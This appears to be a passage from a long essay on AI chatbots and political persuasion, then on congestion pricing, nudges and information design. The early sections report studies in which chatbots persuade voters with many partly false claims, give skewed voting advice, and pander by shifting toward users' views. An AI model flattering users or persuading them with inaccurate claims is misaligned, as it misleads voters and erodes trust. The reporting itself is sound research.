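In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The study covered 707 issues and 19 models, and each model was instructed to persuade the participant of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among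 people who initially disagreed.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models instructed to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than models instructed to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A chatbot therefore doesn't need to know much about its users to influence them, and giving everybody the same arguments could push most of them in the same direction.

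The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average set-up. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model instructed to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.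 In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

Lin and colleagues also studied a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the shift again reached double digits (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The shift in the American presidential race was probably smaller because nearly everyone already had an opinion of Trump, while few people had thought much about psychedelics. This fits the idea that advice has more influence in obscure contests.

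The number of votes changed by a 10-point shift depends on how many people are near the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still votes the same way. In the referendum example, a shift of 2 points changes 2% of votes because voters are spread evenly across the scale. If most voters were near the two ends and only half as many were in the middle as in the example, the same shift would change 1%.

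### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a neutral chat about something else.

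| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it was held to human limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

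Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people in the later study, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance.

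Effects on behaviour faded too. In a separate test, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot are looking for information, writing or working through documents, rather than asking whom to vote for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these three uses made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Many of these messages concerned public services, taxes and courts.

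When people do ask chatbots for voting advice, the answers can be very inaccurate. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' policy views with the parties' positions. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Of the two parties, the far-right PVV came first in about 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

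The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that four other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Poll standing can't fully explain this, since the Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) names the CDA and GroenLinks-PvdA as the parties closing in on the PVV.

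The chatbots recommended one large party to right-wing voters and another to left-wing voters. This error is hard to describe as a lean to the left or the right, because the average barely moves while the parties in between lose votes. Suppose 5% of Dutch voters followed such advice, and it raised the two parties' combined share among them from 35% to 55%. The two parties would gain one percentage point of the national vote, or between one and two of the 150 seats in parliament. The test measured only what the chatbots recommended, not how many people followed the advice.

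### The American midterms of 2026

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools questions from real voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

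On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the testing went through a developers' interface where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

A chatbot that gives a wrong deadline can keep supporters of either party from voting, so the error mainly lowers turnout. It affects the margin if one party's supporters are more likely to use that chatbot.

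NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates who matched their views. Such lists push the two voters in opposite directions, so much of the effect on the vote margin cancels out. They may still discourage people from voting for a candidate of the other party whom they would have liked.

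A chatbot can also influence voters without recommending how to vote. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude about a California campaign finance measure, and Claude summarized it as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Neither description is false, but they would probably appeal to different voters.

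NPR reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to pick up and repeat. If one campaign does this better than its opponent, chatbots' answers could shift in its favour even if the developers change nothing.

### Political lean in ordinary answers

Most large models lean slightly to the left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which argues for chatbots with several voices instead of one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites a similar finding by Santurkar and others, who also found that models represent the opinions of older people poorly. These findings are about the models' answers, and a lean in those answers doesn't necessarily shift users' opinions.

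A chatbot's bias can shift people's political views if it is strong enough. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately biased chatbots, which often persuaded people by changing how a topic was framed. An ordinary chatbot is less biased and hasn't been told to promote a view, so its effect is presumably smaller.

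AI suggestions for finishing a sentence can also shift a writer's views on social issues, even if the writer ignores the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If the writer accepts the suggestions, they also change what other people read.

Small changes to many messages can add up. In a classic model by Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly average their own opinion with what they hear from their neighbours. Suppose two people start at 40 and 60 on the tax question. Without AI, they settle at 50. If a writing assistant makes every message 1 point more favourable to the tax, both are at 50.5 after one round, and they rise by another half point every round, without limit. Real people remember where they started. If each of them gives a fifth of the weight to their original opinion in every round, the average stops rising at 52, which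 is 2 points higher than it would be without the assistant.

### Whether people learn something

Some of the change in opinion may come from learning. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests this by comparing conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced information, discuss an issue with each other and then give their opinion again. Across 4,088 conversations with language models on 65 policy questions, opinions tended to move in the same way as in the earlier polls, including within each political party. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

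The correlation across 65 questions is encouraging if a deliberative poll shows what people think once they have heard both sides. But the conversations could still slant opinion on any single question. Unlike the polls, they also did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together, perhaps because that requires meeting people from the other side.

Direct evidence on political knowledge is weaker. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), most people who tried a prototype chatbot for voting advice agreed that they now understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But people can feel better informed without knowing more. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, people were most impressed by the models that made the most claims, many of them wrong. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) looked at changes in both knowledge and confidence, and found that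 how actively people engaged mattered more than how the chatbot explained things. A user who asks for a quick list of candidates may therefore learn very little.

### Towards the centre or towards the user

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch thinks chatbots will calm politics down. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he tested the most widely used chatbots with survey data on tens of thousands of people's political views. All of them nudged people from the most extreme positions towards more moderate views, closer to those of experts. Grok, from Elon Musk's company, guided conversations towards the centre-right, which pushes most people to the right but moderates those on the far right. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* attributes this moderation partly to how companies train the models.

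A critique in UnHerd points out that Burn-Murdoch's test used language models in place of real users. A simulated extremist may be easier to persuade than a human one. UnHerd also disputes his description of Grok as centre-right, given Grok's history of spreading conspiracy theories.

*AI Pandering* reports nearly the opposite result. It also used language models to play the users, but gave them political personalities and had them discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60 to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's original view. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with the most extreme users.

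The two findings can both be true, because Burn-Murdoch measured where the user ended up and *AI Pandering* measured how far the chatbot moved. Suppose a user is at 90 on the tax question and a chatbot would normally answer from 50, but after a few messages it adapts and answers from 75. If the user moves a fifth of the way towards it, they end at 87. The chatbot has pandered, but the user has still become more moderate, though less so than if the chatbot had stayed at 50, in which case they would have ended at 82. If the chatbot moves to 90 and supplies new arguments, the user may become more extreme, or only more certain.

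Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that people who use AI to write a political reply tend to get one that affirms the views already expressed in the discussion, in politer language, so positions move apart while hostility falls. Its main hypothesis is about changes after ChatGPT's launch, but Reddit communities were already drifting apart before then for other reasons, as an earlier section described.

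Even if chatbots draw people towards expert opinion, this isn't obviously a gain. Experts are much more likely to be right about whether a vaccine is safe than someone who has read a few posts, so a public that accepts their answer will make fewer dangerous mistakes. Economists can estimate how much money a tax would raise, but they have no special authority on whether it is fair. If a chatbot presents the safety of the vaccine and the fairness of the tax as both settled by experts, it misrepresents a disagreement about values as a factual error.

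The centre of public opinion also shifts over time. Votes for women were once a fringe demand, and a chatbot trained on the newspapers of the time would have steered people away from it. If experts are wrong, a population that has moved towards their views shares their error, which affects majority votes as described in the section on shared errors. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* uses the term "manufactured consensus" for agreement that comes from many people talking to a chatbot with a single voice.

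Chatbots can also widen a debate instead of narrowing it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a chatbot did so even when people knew it was an AI. The effect on debate seems to depend a lot on whether developers design a chatbot to give an answer or to supply arguments that nobody has made yet.

### The case for small effects

Campaigns rarely change many votes. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. Chatbots will probably face the same limits, because people with firm opinions are hard to move, most people pay little attention to politics, and they hear competing messages from other sources. Participants in the persuasion experiments were also paid. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues accept would be hard to reproduce in daily life.

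Some experiments have also found less to worry about. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree about tailoring, but in their larger 2025 study a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

These limits apply less to advice than to advertising. A campaign has to find undecided voters and hold their attention, whereas people bring their own questions to a chatbot. NPR describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rival advertisements also partly cancel each other out, but someone who asks only one chatbot gets only one set of answers.

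People also return for more conversations, so the shifts can add up. Suppose each conversation moves a user's opinion by 1 point in the same direction, and 40% of any change survives a month. With one conversation a month, the total just after each conversation approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67 points. With one a week, it approaches about 5 points. The total would be smaller if later conversations only repeated the same arguments, and larger if part of the change lasts, as the follow-up after 5 to 10 months suggests.

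But if ordinary answers favour neither side, their effects don't add up to a shift in opinion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about m, the net share of users whom ordinary advice moves to one side, which the persuasion experiments don't measure. Researchers could measure it by randomly giving some voters an ordinary chatbot in the weeks before an election and asking both groups afterwards how they voted. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points reliably would take about 10,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers also asked about voting intentions beforehand. A difference of 0.2 points would still move the margin by 32,000 votes in the example of 40 million voters, but detecting it would take about a million people in each group.

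## Mechanism design: changing the rules or the prices

More information would not help the two-road town, because once every driver knows both roads, they all take the back road and spend 60 minutes on it. Mechanism design changes people's payoffs rather than their beliefs. An authority chooses rules, prices or penalties so that people who pursue their own interests produce a good collective result. On a road, the usual mechanism is a toll.

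### A toll on the back road

The best split puts half the drivers on each road. At that split, a driver who chooses the back road saves 20 minutes but delays the others by 20 minutes in total, and has no reason to take that delay into account. A back-road toll equal to the value of 20 minutes would give drivers a reason. If they value an hour at £12, the toll is £4.

With the toll, the back road costs each user 20 + 40x minutes of driving plus the equivalent of 20 more. Drivers keep switching to it until this equals the 60 minutes on the motorway:

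40 + 40x = 60, so x = 0.5.

The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 50, the social optimum, although everyone is still choosing selfishly.

No driver is better off yet, because those on the back road spend 40 minutes and pay a toll worth another 20 minutes, while those on the motorway spend 60. The only gain is the revenue, which is £2 per driver in the town, or 10 minutes' worth. If the town refunds it equally to all drivers, whichever road they take, everyone ends up with the equivalent of a 50-minute trip. If the town wastes the money, drivers gain nothing. Even with the refund, drivers who knew the back road before the app existed are worse off than before, when their trip took 32 minutes.

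The toll doesn't have to be exactly right to help. If it is worth t minutes, with t between 0 and 40, then x = 1 − t/40 and the average trip takes 60 − t + t²/40 minutes. A toll worth 10 or 30 minutes brings the average down to 52.5 minutes, which achieves three-quarters of the possible gain.

Some drivers can gain without a refund if people value their time differently. Suppose half of them value an hour at £18 and half at £6. Saving 20 minutes is worth £6 to each driver in the first group and £2 to each in the second, so at any toll between those amounts, the first group takes the back road and the second takes the motorway. At £4, each driver in the first group gains £2 before any refund, and those in the second break even.

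### New York's congestion charge

The economist William Vickrey proposed road pricing for Manhattan in the 1950s. It began on January 5, 2025, after several failed attempts. Most car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, and $2.25 overnight. Passengers pay an extra $0.75 per taxi trip and $1.50 per ride-hailing trip. *A validated multi-agent simulation test bed to evaluate congestion pricing policies*, a 2020 paper on New York, calls real schemes of this kind second best. An ideal scheme would price every road according to its current traffic.

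The effect is hard to measure because the toll may change traffic across the region. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that New York has no obvious control group of unaffected travellers. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) therefore used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities.

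| Roads or trips | Change in average speed |
|---|---|
| Roads inside the toll zone | +11% |
| Roads outside it where at least 80% of drivers are going to or from the zone | +6.4% |
| Trips into the zone | +3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | +4% |
| Trips out of the zone | +6.2% |
| Trips entirely outside it | +0.4 to 1.9% |

Opponents had expected drivers to avoid the zone and clog the roads around it. In a survey before the launch, most economists were unsure what would happen on those roads. Cook and colleagues found little sign that traffic there slowed. When people stop driving to Manhattan, they also free space on every road they used to take there, and removing a few cars from a crowded road can raise speeds a lot.

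Speeds in the zone rose by 15% in the first four months and then settled at 10% above what they would otherwise have been. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back when they learned that traffic was moving faster. If a city builds a new road, returning drivers can use up the whole gain in speed. Drivers who return to the zone still have to pay the toll, so some of the gain remains.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subway and buses and receives the toll revenue, reports a smaller change in speed. According to its *ICYMI* (2026), 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, but weekday speeds there were only 4% higher than in 2024. Both speed figures could be right if traffic would have slowed without the toll, as the zone's buses did in 2023 and 2024. The MTA also cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% drop in the zone's fine-particle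 pollution, whereas Cook and colleagues found no detectable change.

SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that weekday entries kept falling in the second year and, from March to mid-September, were 3.4% below the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, but those by taxis and ride-hailing cars, which make up over a third of the total, rose by 2%. Their per-trip charge is low, and faster streets may have attracted more of them. The city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its public records, so it is unclear whether traffic in the zone is still getting faster.

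### Who gained in New York

Most drivers who pay the toll seem to lose from it. According to draft slides by Cook and colleagues, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, private cars made 274,000 trips a day into the zone, paying $7.90 on average and saving just under 3 minutes per trip. If an hour is worth $40, their drivers lost about $1.7 million a day in total. Drivers on another 27.3 million trips a day paid no toll and saved about 12 seconds per trip, for a total gain of $3.6 million. Gizmodo's *Turns out congestion pricing has been good for drivers in the suburbs* gives a more recent figure of eight seconds. Taxi passengers also gained a little, because their surcharge is small.

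In an earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), Cook and colleagues estimated that a driver going to the zone gains from the toll only if they value an hour of their time at more than $153. For drivers as a whole, the threshold is at most $21. New York's drivers gained as a group before anyone spent the revenue, because so many of them benefited without paying, whereas nobody in the two-road town gains until the revenue is returned.

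The MTA collected more than $550 million in the first year after costs, and is using it to support $15 billion of work on subway lines, stations, trains and buses rather than returning it to drivers in cash. A driver who pays the toll and never takes public transport gets little of it back. The toll also benefits people who do not travel. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (2026), Chikish, Colman and colleagues found that ambulances reached emergencies faster after the toll began, a gain that the usual cost-benefit studies leave out.

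### What advice alone has achieved on roads

Attempts to persuade people to drive less have mostly failed. *What We Can Learn from Five Naturalistic Field Experiments* (Kristal and Whillans, 2019) describes trials with 68,915 employees of a large organisation. Letters and emails encouraging car-sharing did not increase it. In one trial, 1,000 people received personal travel plans with bus timetables, cycling routes, possible car-sharing partners and discounts. Only 21 took up any of the offers, according to Workplace Insight (2020). In four of the five experiments, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero by a test designed to rule out even small effects.

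Navigation apps change how people drive by offering each driver a faster trip. Someone who shares a car, by contrast, puts up with waiting and detours, while most of the benefit goes to other people on the road. Even personalized advice leaves those incentives as they are. A $9 toll changes them because a driver who leaves the car at home saves the money.

The comparison somewhat favors the toll, because New York's unusually good subway gave drivers an alternative that many commuters lack, and the toll is much more unpleasant than a letter. But these are also reasons to expect advice alone to do little where driving is each person's best choice.

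### Nudges in journals and in government

The car-sharing letters were nudges, which do have some effect elsewhere. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that design nudges for government programmes. The trials covered 23 million people.

| Trials | Average rise in take-up | As a percentage of the starting level |
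|---|---|---|
| In academic journals | 8.7 points | 33.4% |
| By the two nudge units | 1.4 points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points, but chance typically moves a small trial's result by 4 points. The result then has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see only effects of about 8 points or more.

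The 2020 working version of *RCTs to Scale* reports that most people who predicted the nudge units' average effect guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having. If all 23 million people had received a nudge of that strength, about 320,000 more of them would have taken up whatever it promoted, perhaps for little more than the cost of rewriting a letter. But take-up measures what individuals do, and if they are competing for a fixed number of places, 320,000 more applicants won't increase the number of people who get one.

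### Whether individual measures distract from changes to the system

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioural scientists who once promoted nudges, now think that doing so may have done harm. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, they distinguish measures that help individuals make better choices within the existing rules (the i-frame) from measures that change the rules (the s-frame). By this definition, most advice belongs to the i-frame and a toll belongs to the s-frame. Their argument has four main premises.

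Individual measures usually achieve little. DellaVigna and Linos's results support this, although some nudges could work well even if the average effect is small.

Second, even a measure that succeeds in changing individuals' choices may leave the total unchanged. When Swiss electricity suppliers made a more expensive green tariff the default, over 85% of households stayed on it for years. But Chater and Loewenstein point out that the suppliers did not immediately generate any more green power. They assigned existing green power to these customers, and everyone else got a less green mix. If the default spread until green power ran short, its price might rise enough to attract investment, but the higher price would also drive people off the tariff.

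The third premise, which matters most to the argument, is that individual measures weaken support for changes to the system. Chater and Loewenstein cite psychological evidence that people tend to see a problem in one way at a time, and that those who have taken one step against a danger feel less need for others. More directly, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found in experiments that people supported a carbon tax less when they heard about a possible green-energy nudge. In Japan, households asked to report what they had done to save energy also supported a carbon tax less.

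This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. In a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite, environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for policies only slightly. In the carbon tax experiments, support rose again when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. The loss of support may therefore come from exaggerated claims about nudges, which accurate information can correct.

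The last premise is that companies promote individual measures to avoid regulation. In the early 2000s the oil company BP popularised the personal carbon footprint, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein describe similar campaigns on other issues. These cases support the claim about companies' motives, but they don't measure how much regulation the campaigns prevented.

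Chater and Loewenstein add that the demand for randomized trials favours measures aimed at individuals. Researchers can easily send different taxpayers two versions of a letter, but can rarely give two halves of a country different tax systems. This bias is a further drawback of the standard trial, which misses aggregate effects when the measure is advice.

Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, agrees with the criticism and goes further, tracing the problem to behavioural science's preoccupation with human weakness. Others defend a role for individuals, since governments seldom change a system until many people demand it. Many advocates of nudges have long treated them as an addition to taxes and laws, and the campaign against smoking combined warning labels, taxes and bans. Chater and Loewenstein accept that both kinds of measure can be useful and that many changes to the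 system fail or backfire. They later set out research on such changes in *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research* (Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024).

New York's experience supports both sides. The toll achieved what letters to commuters had not, but it took about 70 years to introduce, and a city can send letters in the meantime. Cook and colleagues cite research by Dreyfuss and by Yang showing that voters' support for the toll grew after it started. Dreyfuss suggests that people struggle to predict how traffic will adjust. If so, a chatbot that explained the adjustment could increase support for a toll, whereas one that only helped each commuter find a quicker route might reduce support. The nudge experiments tested neither kind of advice.

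### What a mechanism needs

Somebody must have the authority to charge or forbid. New York State authorised its toll in 2019, but the federal government also had to approve it, and after Donald Trump returned to office his administration tried to withdraw that approval. A federal judge ruled for the MTA in March 2026. The government appealed in June, arguing that an agency can reconsider its own approvals (Streetsblog NYC, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). In July the appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected an attempt by two suburban counties to pause the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The government's appeal was still pending at the end of November (Streetsblog NYC, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). The company behind a navigation app has no such authority over roads, so it can only change what it recommends.

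The authority must also be able to measure the harm, or something close to it. Cameras can count cars entering Manhattan, but a driver who parks immediately pays the same $9 as one who circles the zone all afternoon. Shared errors are harder to measure because nobody can see whether a forecaster worked alone or copied a chatbot.

A reward can sometimes get round this. If ten forecasters in the inflation example all ask the chatbot, the error variance of their average is 0.205. If one of them works alone instead, that person's error variance rises from 0.25 to 1, but the error variance of the group's average falls to 0.177. Paying each forecaster for individual accuracy therefore gives all of them a reason to ask the chatbot, while paying them for the accuracy of the group's average gives at least one of them a reason not to. The organiser can calculate the payment once the inflation figure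 is out, without knowing who asked.

Finally, to set the right toll, the authority needs to know how much drivers value their time. Drivers have a reason to misstate this if they think their answer will affect what they pay. The authority can instead learn it by changing the toll and counting the cars. Politics also affects the price. In New York, the MTA's board had approved a $15 toll, but the state reduced it to $9 before the launch. It is due to rise to $12 in 2028.

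### Why opinion can't have a price

Political opinion meets none of the three requirements. A government that could charge people for holding a view, or for taking a chatbot's advice on how to vote, could use the charge against its opponents. The secret ballot exists to prevent that kind of pressure. Nor can anyone measure the harm of a vote without first deciding which result would be right. Everyone on the two roads agrees that shorter trips are better, but voters use an election to settle what they want. No authority can therefore know the best result beforehand and set a price to reach it.

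Rules for the adviser are easier to justify. A law could ban campaigns from paying for a place in a chatbot's answers, much as laws already limit other political advertising. It could also penalise companies whose chatbots give voters the wrong deadline or polling day. The tests before the 2026 midterms showed that such mistakes can be measured, and a regulator can identify them without judging anyone's opinion. But rules like these would not stop a chatbot from drawing millions of people towards one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree.

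### When the rules decide whom advice helps

The effect of advice also depends on the rules in force. School admissions are a clear example. Suppose 300 children apply to three schools with 100 places each. Every family values school A at 9, school B at 6 and school C at nothing. Each school first admits children who listed it first, drawing lots if there are too many, and only then considers those who listed it second. Boston used this type of rule until 2005.

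If every family lists the schools honestly, each child has a one-in-three chance of getting into each school, and the average outcome is worth 5. An adviser tells one family to list B first. Because no other family does, that family's child is certain to get into B, which is worth 6.

| Families who get advice | Each advised family | Each other family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (the first to ask) | 5 | 5 |
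| 60 | 6 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 4.50 | 5 |
| 300 | 5 | – | 5 |

The average does not change, because the number of places at each school is fixed. The advised families gain by taking places at B that honest families would otherwise have had as a second choice. When everyone has good advice, 120 families list B first and 180 list A first. Both choices are then worth 5, so the advantage disappears. If a chatbot instead told all 300 families to list B first, any family that ignored it and listed A first would be certain of a place at A.

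In 2008 the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed Boston's old rule with a model in which some families list schools honestly and others choose their lists strategically. They showed that honest families in effect lose their priority at a school to strategic ones, and that strategic families do at least as well in the best equilibrium under the old rule as under its replacement. Better-informed parents may therefore have had a reason to defend the old rule.

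Under the new rule, a school holds places only provisionally while it considers applicants whom other schools have turned down. A family that lists A first and fails to get in has the same chance at B as if it had listed B first. Listing schools in true order of preference is then the best strategy whatever others do, so even an expensive adviser can't help a family gain an advantage by misstating its preferences. An adviser can still help a family that lists schools in the wrong order by mistake, and the place that family gains may come from someone else. But the same advice is right for every family, however many follow it, and families that already list their true order don't need it.

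Auctions have the same two kinds of rule. If the winner pays the amount they bid, each bidder tries to guess how low a bid will still win, and a bidder with a good adviser has an advantage. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them.

A toll changes the effect of route advice in a similar way, but the toll's effect also depends on that advice. Suppose the two-road town introduces its toll when only 30% of drivers know the back road. For them, the 32-minute drive plus a toll equivalent to 20 minutes comes to 52, still better than 60 on the other road, so they all keep using the back road and the average trip stays at 51.6 minutes. The average falls to 50 only when an app tells more people about the back road. Further adoption then does no harm, because once the back road takes 40 minutes, the toll leaves other app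 users no reason to switch to it. Without the toll, the same app would eventually raise the average to 60.

The app has to count the toll as well as the time. If it recommends whichever road is quicker and all the drivers follow its advice, each will spend 60 minutes on the back road and pay the £4 toll.

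## Coordinated advice: telling different people different things

A navigation app company can't charge drivers a toll, but it can choose what to tell each of them. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys what an adviser can achieve this way. Information design means choosing what to tell each person, without changing their payoffs, so that people who act on what they are told produce a good collective result.

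Since nobody has to follow the advice, it must satisfy the obedience constraint, which requires that each person, knowing how recommendations are made, still prefers to follow their own. For any road A that the adviser recommends and any other road B, this means

expected time on A, given the advice to take A ≤ expected time on B, given the advice to take A.

The adviser can do just as well by sending only recommendations. Each driver would respond to any other message by choosing a road, so the adviser can name that road instead.

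In the two-road town, the average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 50 if half the drivers took the slow motorway. If the app recommends the motorway to a random half, those drivers know that the back road now takes 40 minutes, so they would save 20 minutes by disobeying. If the app sends a larger share x to the back road, disobeying saves 40(1 − x) minutes, which is more than zero unless x is 1. So the only advice that everyone will follow is to take the back road, which they all do already.

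### Correlated equilibrium

In other situations, private advice helps even when the adviser has no special knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). The numbers below come from one of his examples, as retold by Forges and Ray (2024) in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. This version leaves out a third option that nobody uses when advised. Two boats share a small lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. The table gives one boat's payoff.

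| This boat | Other boat fishes lightly | Other boat fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Fishes lightly | 6 | 2 |
| Fishes heavily | 7 | 0 |

Without advice, there is one equilibrium in which one boat fishes heavily and gets 7 while the other fishes lightly and gets 2. In another, each boat chooses at random and averages 4.67. Suppose a harbour master now picks one of three plans with equal probability: both boats fish lightly, only the first fishes heavily, or only the second does. He tells each captain only whether to fish heavily or lightly.

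A captain who hears "heavily" knows the other boat will fish lightly, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. A captain who hears "lightly" can't tell whether the other heard "lightly" or "heavily". Obeying earns 6 or 2, an average of 4, while disobeying earns 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. Both captains therefore obey, and each averages 5. This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of private recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying. If the harbour master announced the plan publicly, it would fail whenever he told both to fish lightly, because each would then prefer to fish heavily.

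The captain told to fish lightly obeys for fear of meeting another boat that is fishing heavily. A driver told to take the motorway has no such fear, since the back road is always faster when some drivers stay off it. In some games, players who wouldn't obey advice after hearing it can be persuaded to commit to it in advance. Forges and Ray describe a game in which neither player would obey a mediator's recommendations after hearing them, but both would agree beforehand to be bound by them. This doesn't work in the two-road town, because drivers who agreed to be bound would average 50 minutes, while one who refused could take the back road in 40.

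### A back road that is sometimes blocked

An adviser can give drivers a reason to follow its advice if it has information they lack. Das, Kamenica and Mirka showed in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* that an adviser can use drivers' uncertainty about road conditions to reduce congestion. Suppose that on 20% of days an obstruction on the back road makes the trip take 100 + 40x minutes. Drivers know how often this happens, but only the app has information on whether it has happened today.

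With no information, drivers expect the back road to take 0.8(20 + 40x) + 0.2(100 + 40x) = 36 + 40x minutes. More of them take it until the expected time reaches 60 minutes, at x = 0.6. If the app shows everyone whether the back road is blocked, they all take it on clear days and the motorway on blocked days, and spend 60 minutes either way.

The app could instead advise each driver privately. On clear days, it would send a random half to the back road and the other half to the motorway. On blocked days, it would send everyone to the motorway.

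| What drivers learn | Clear days (min) | Blocked days (min) | Average trip (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
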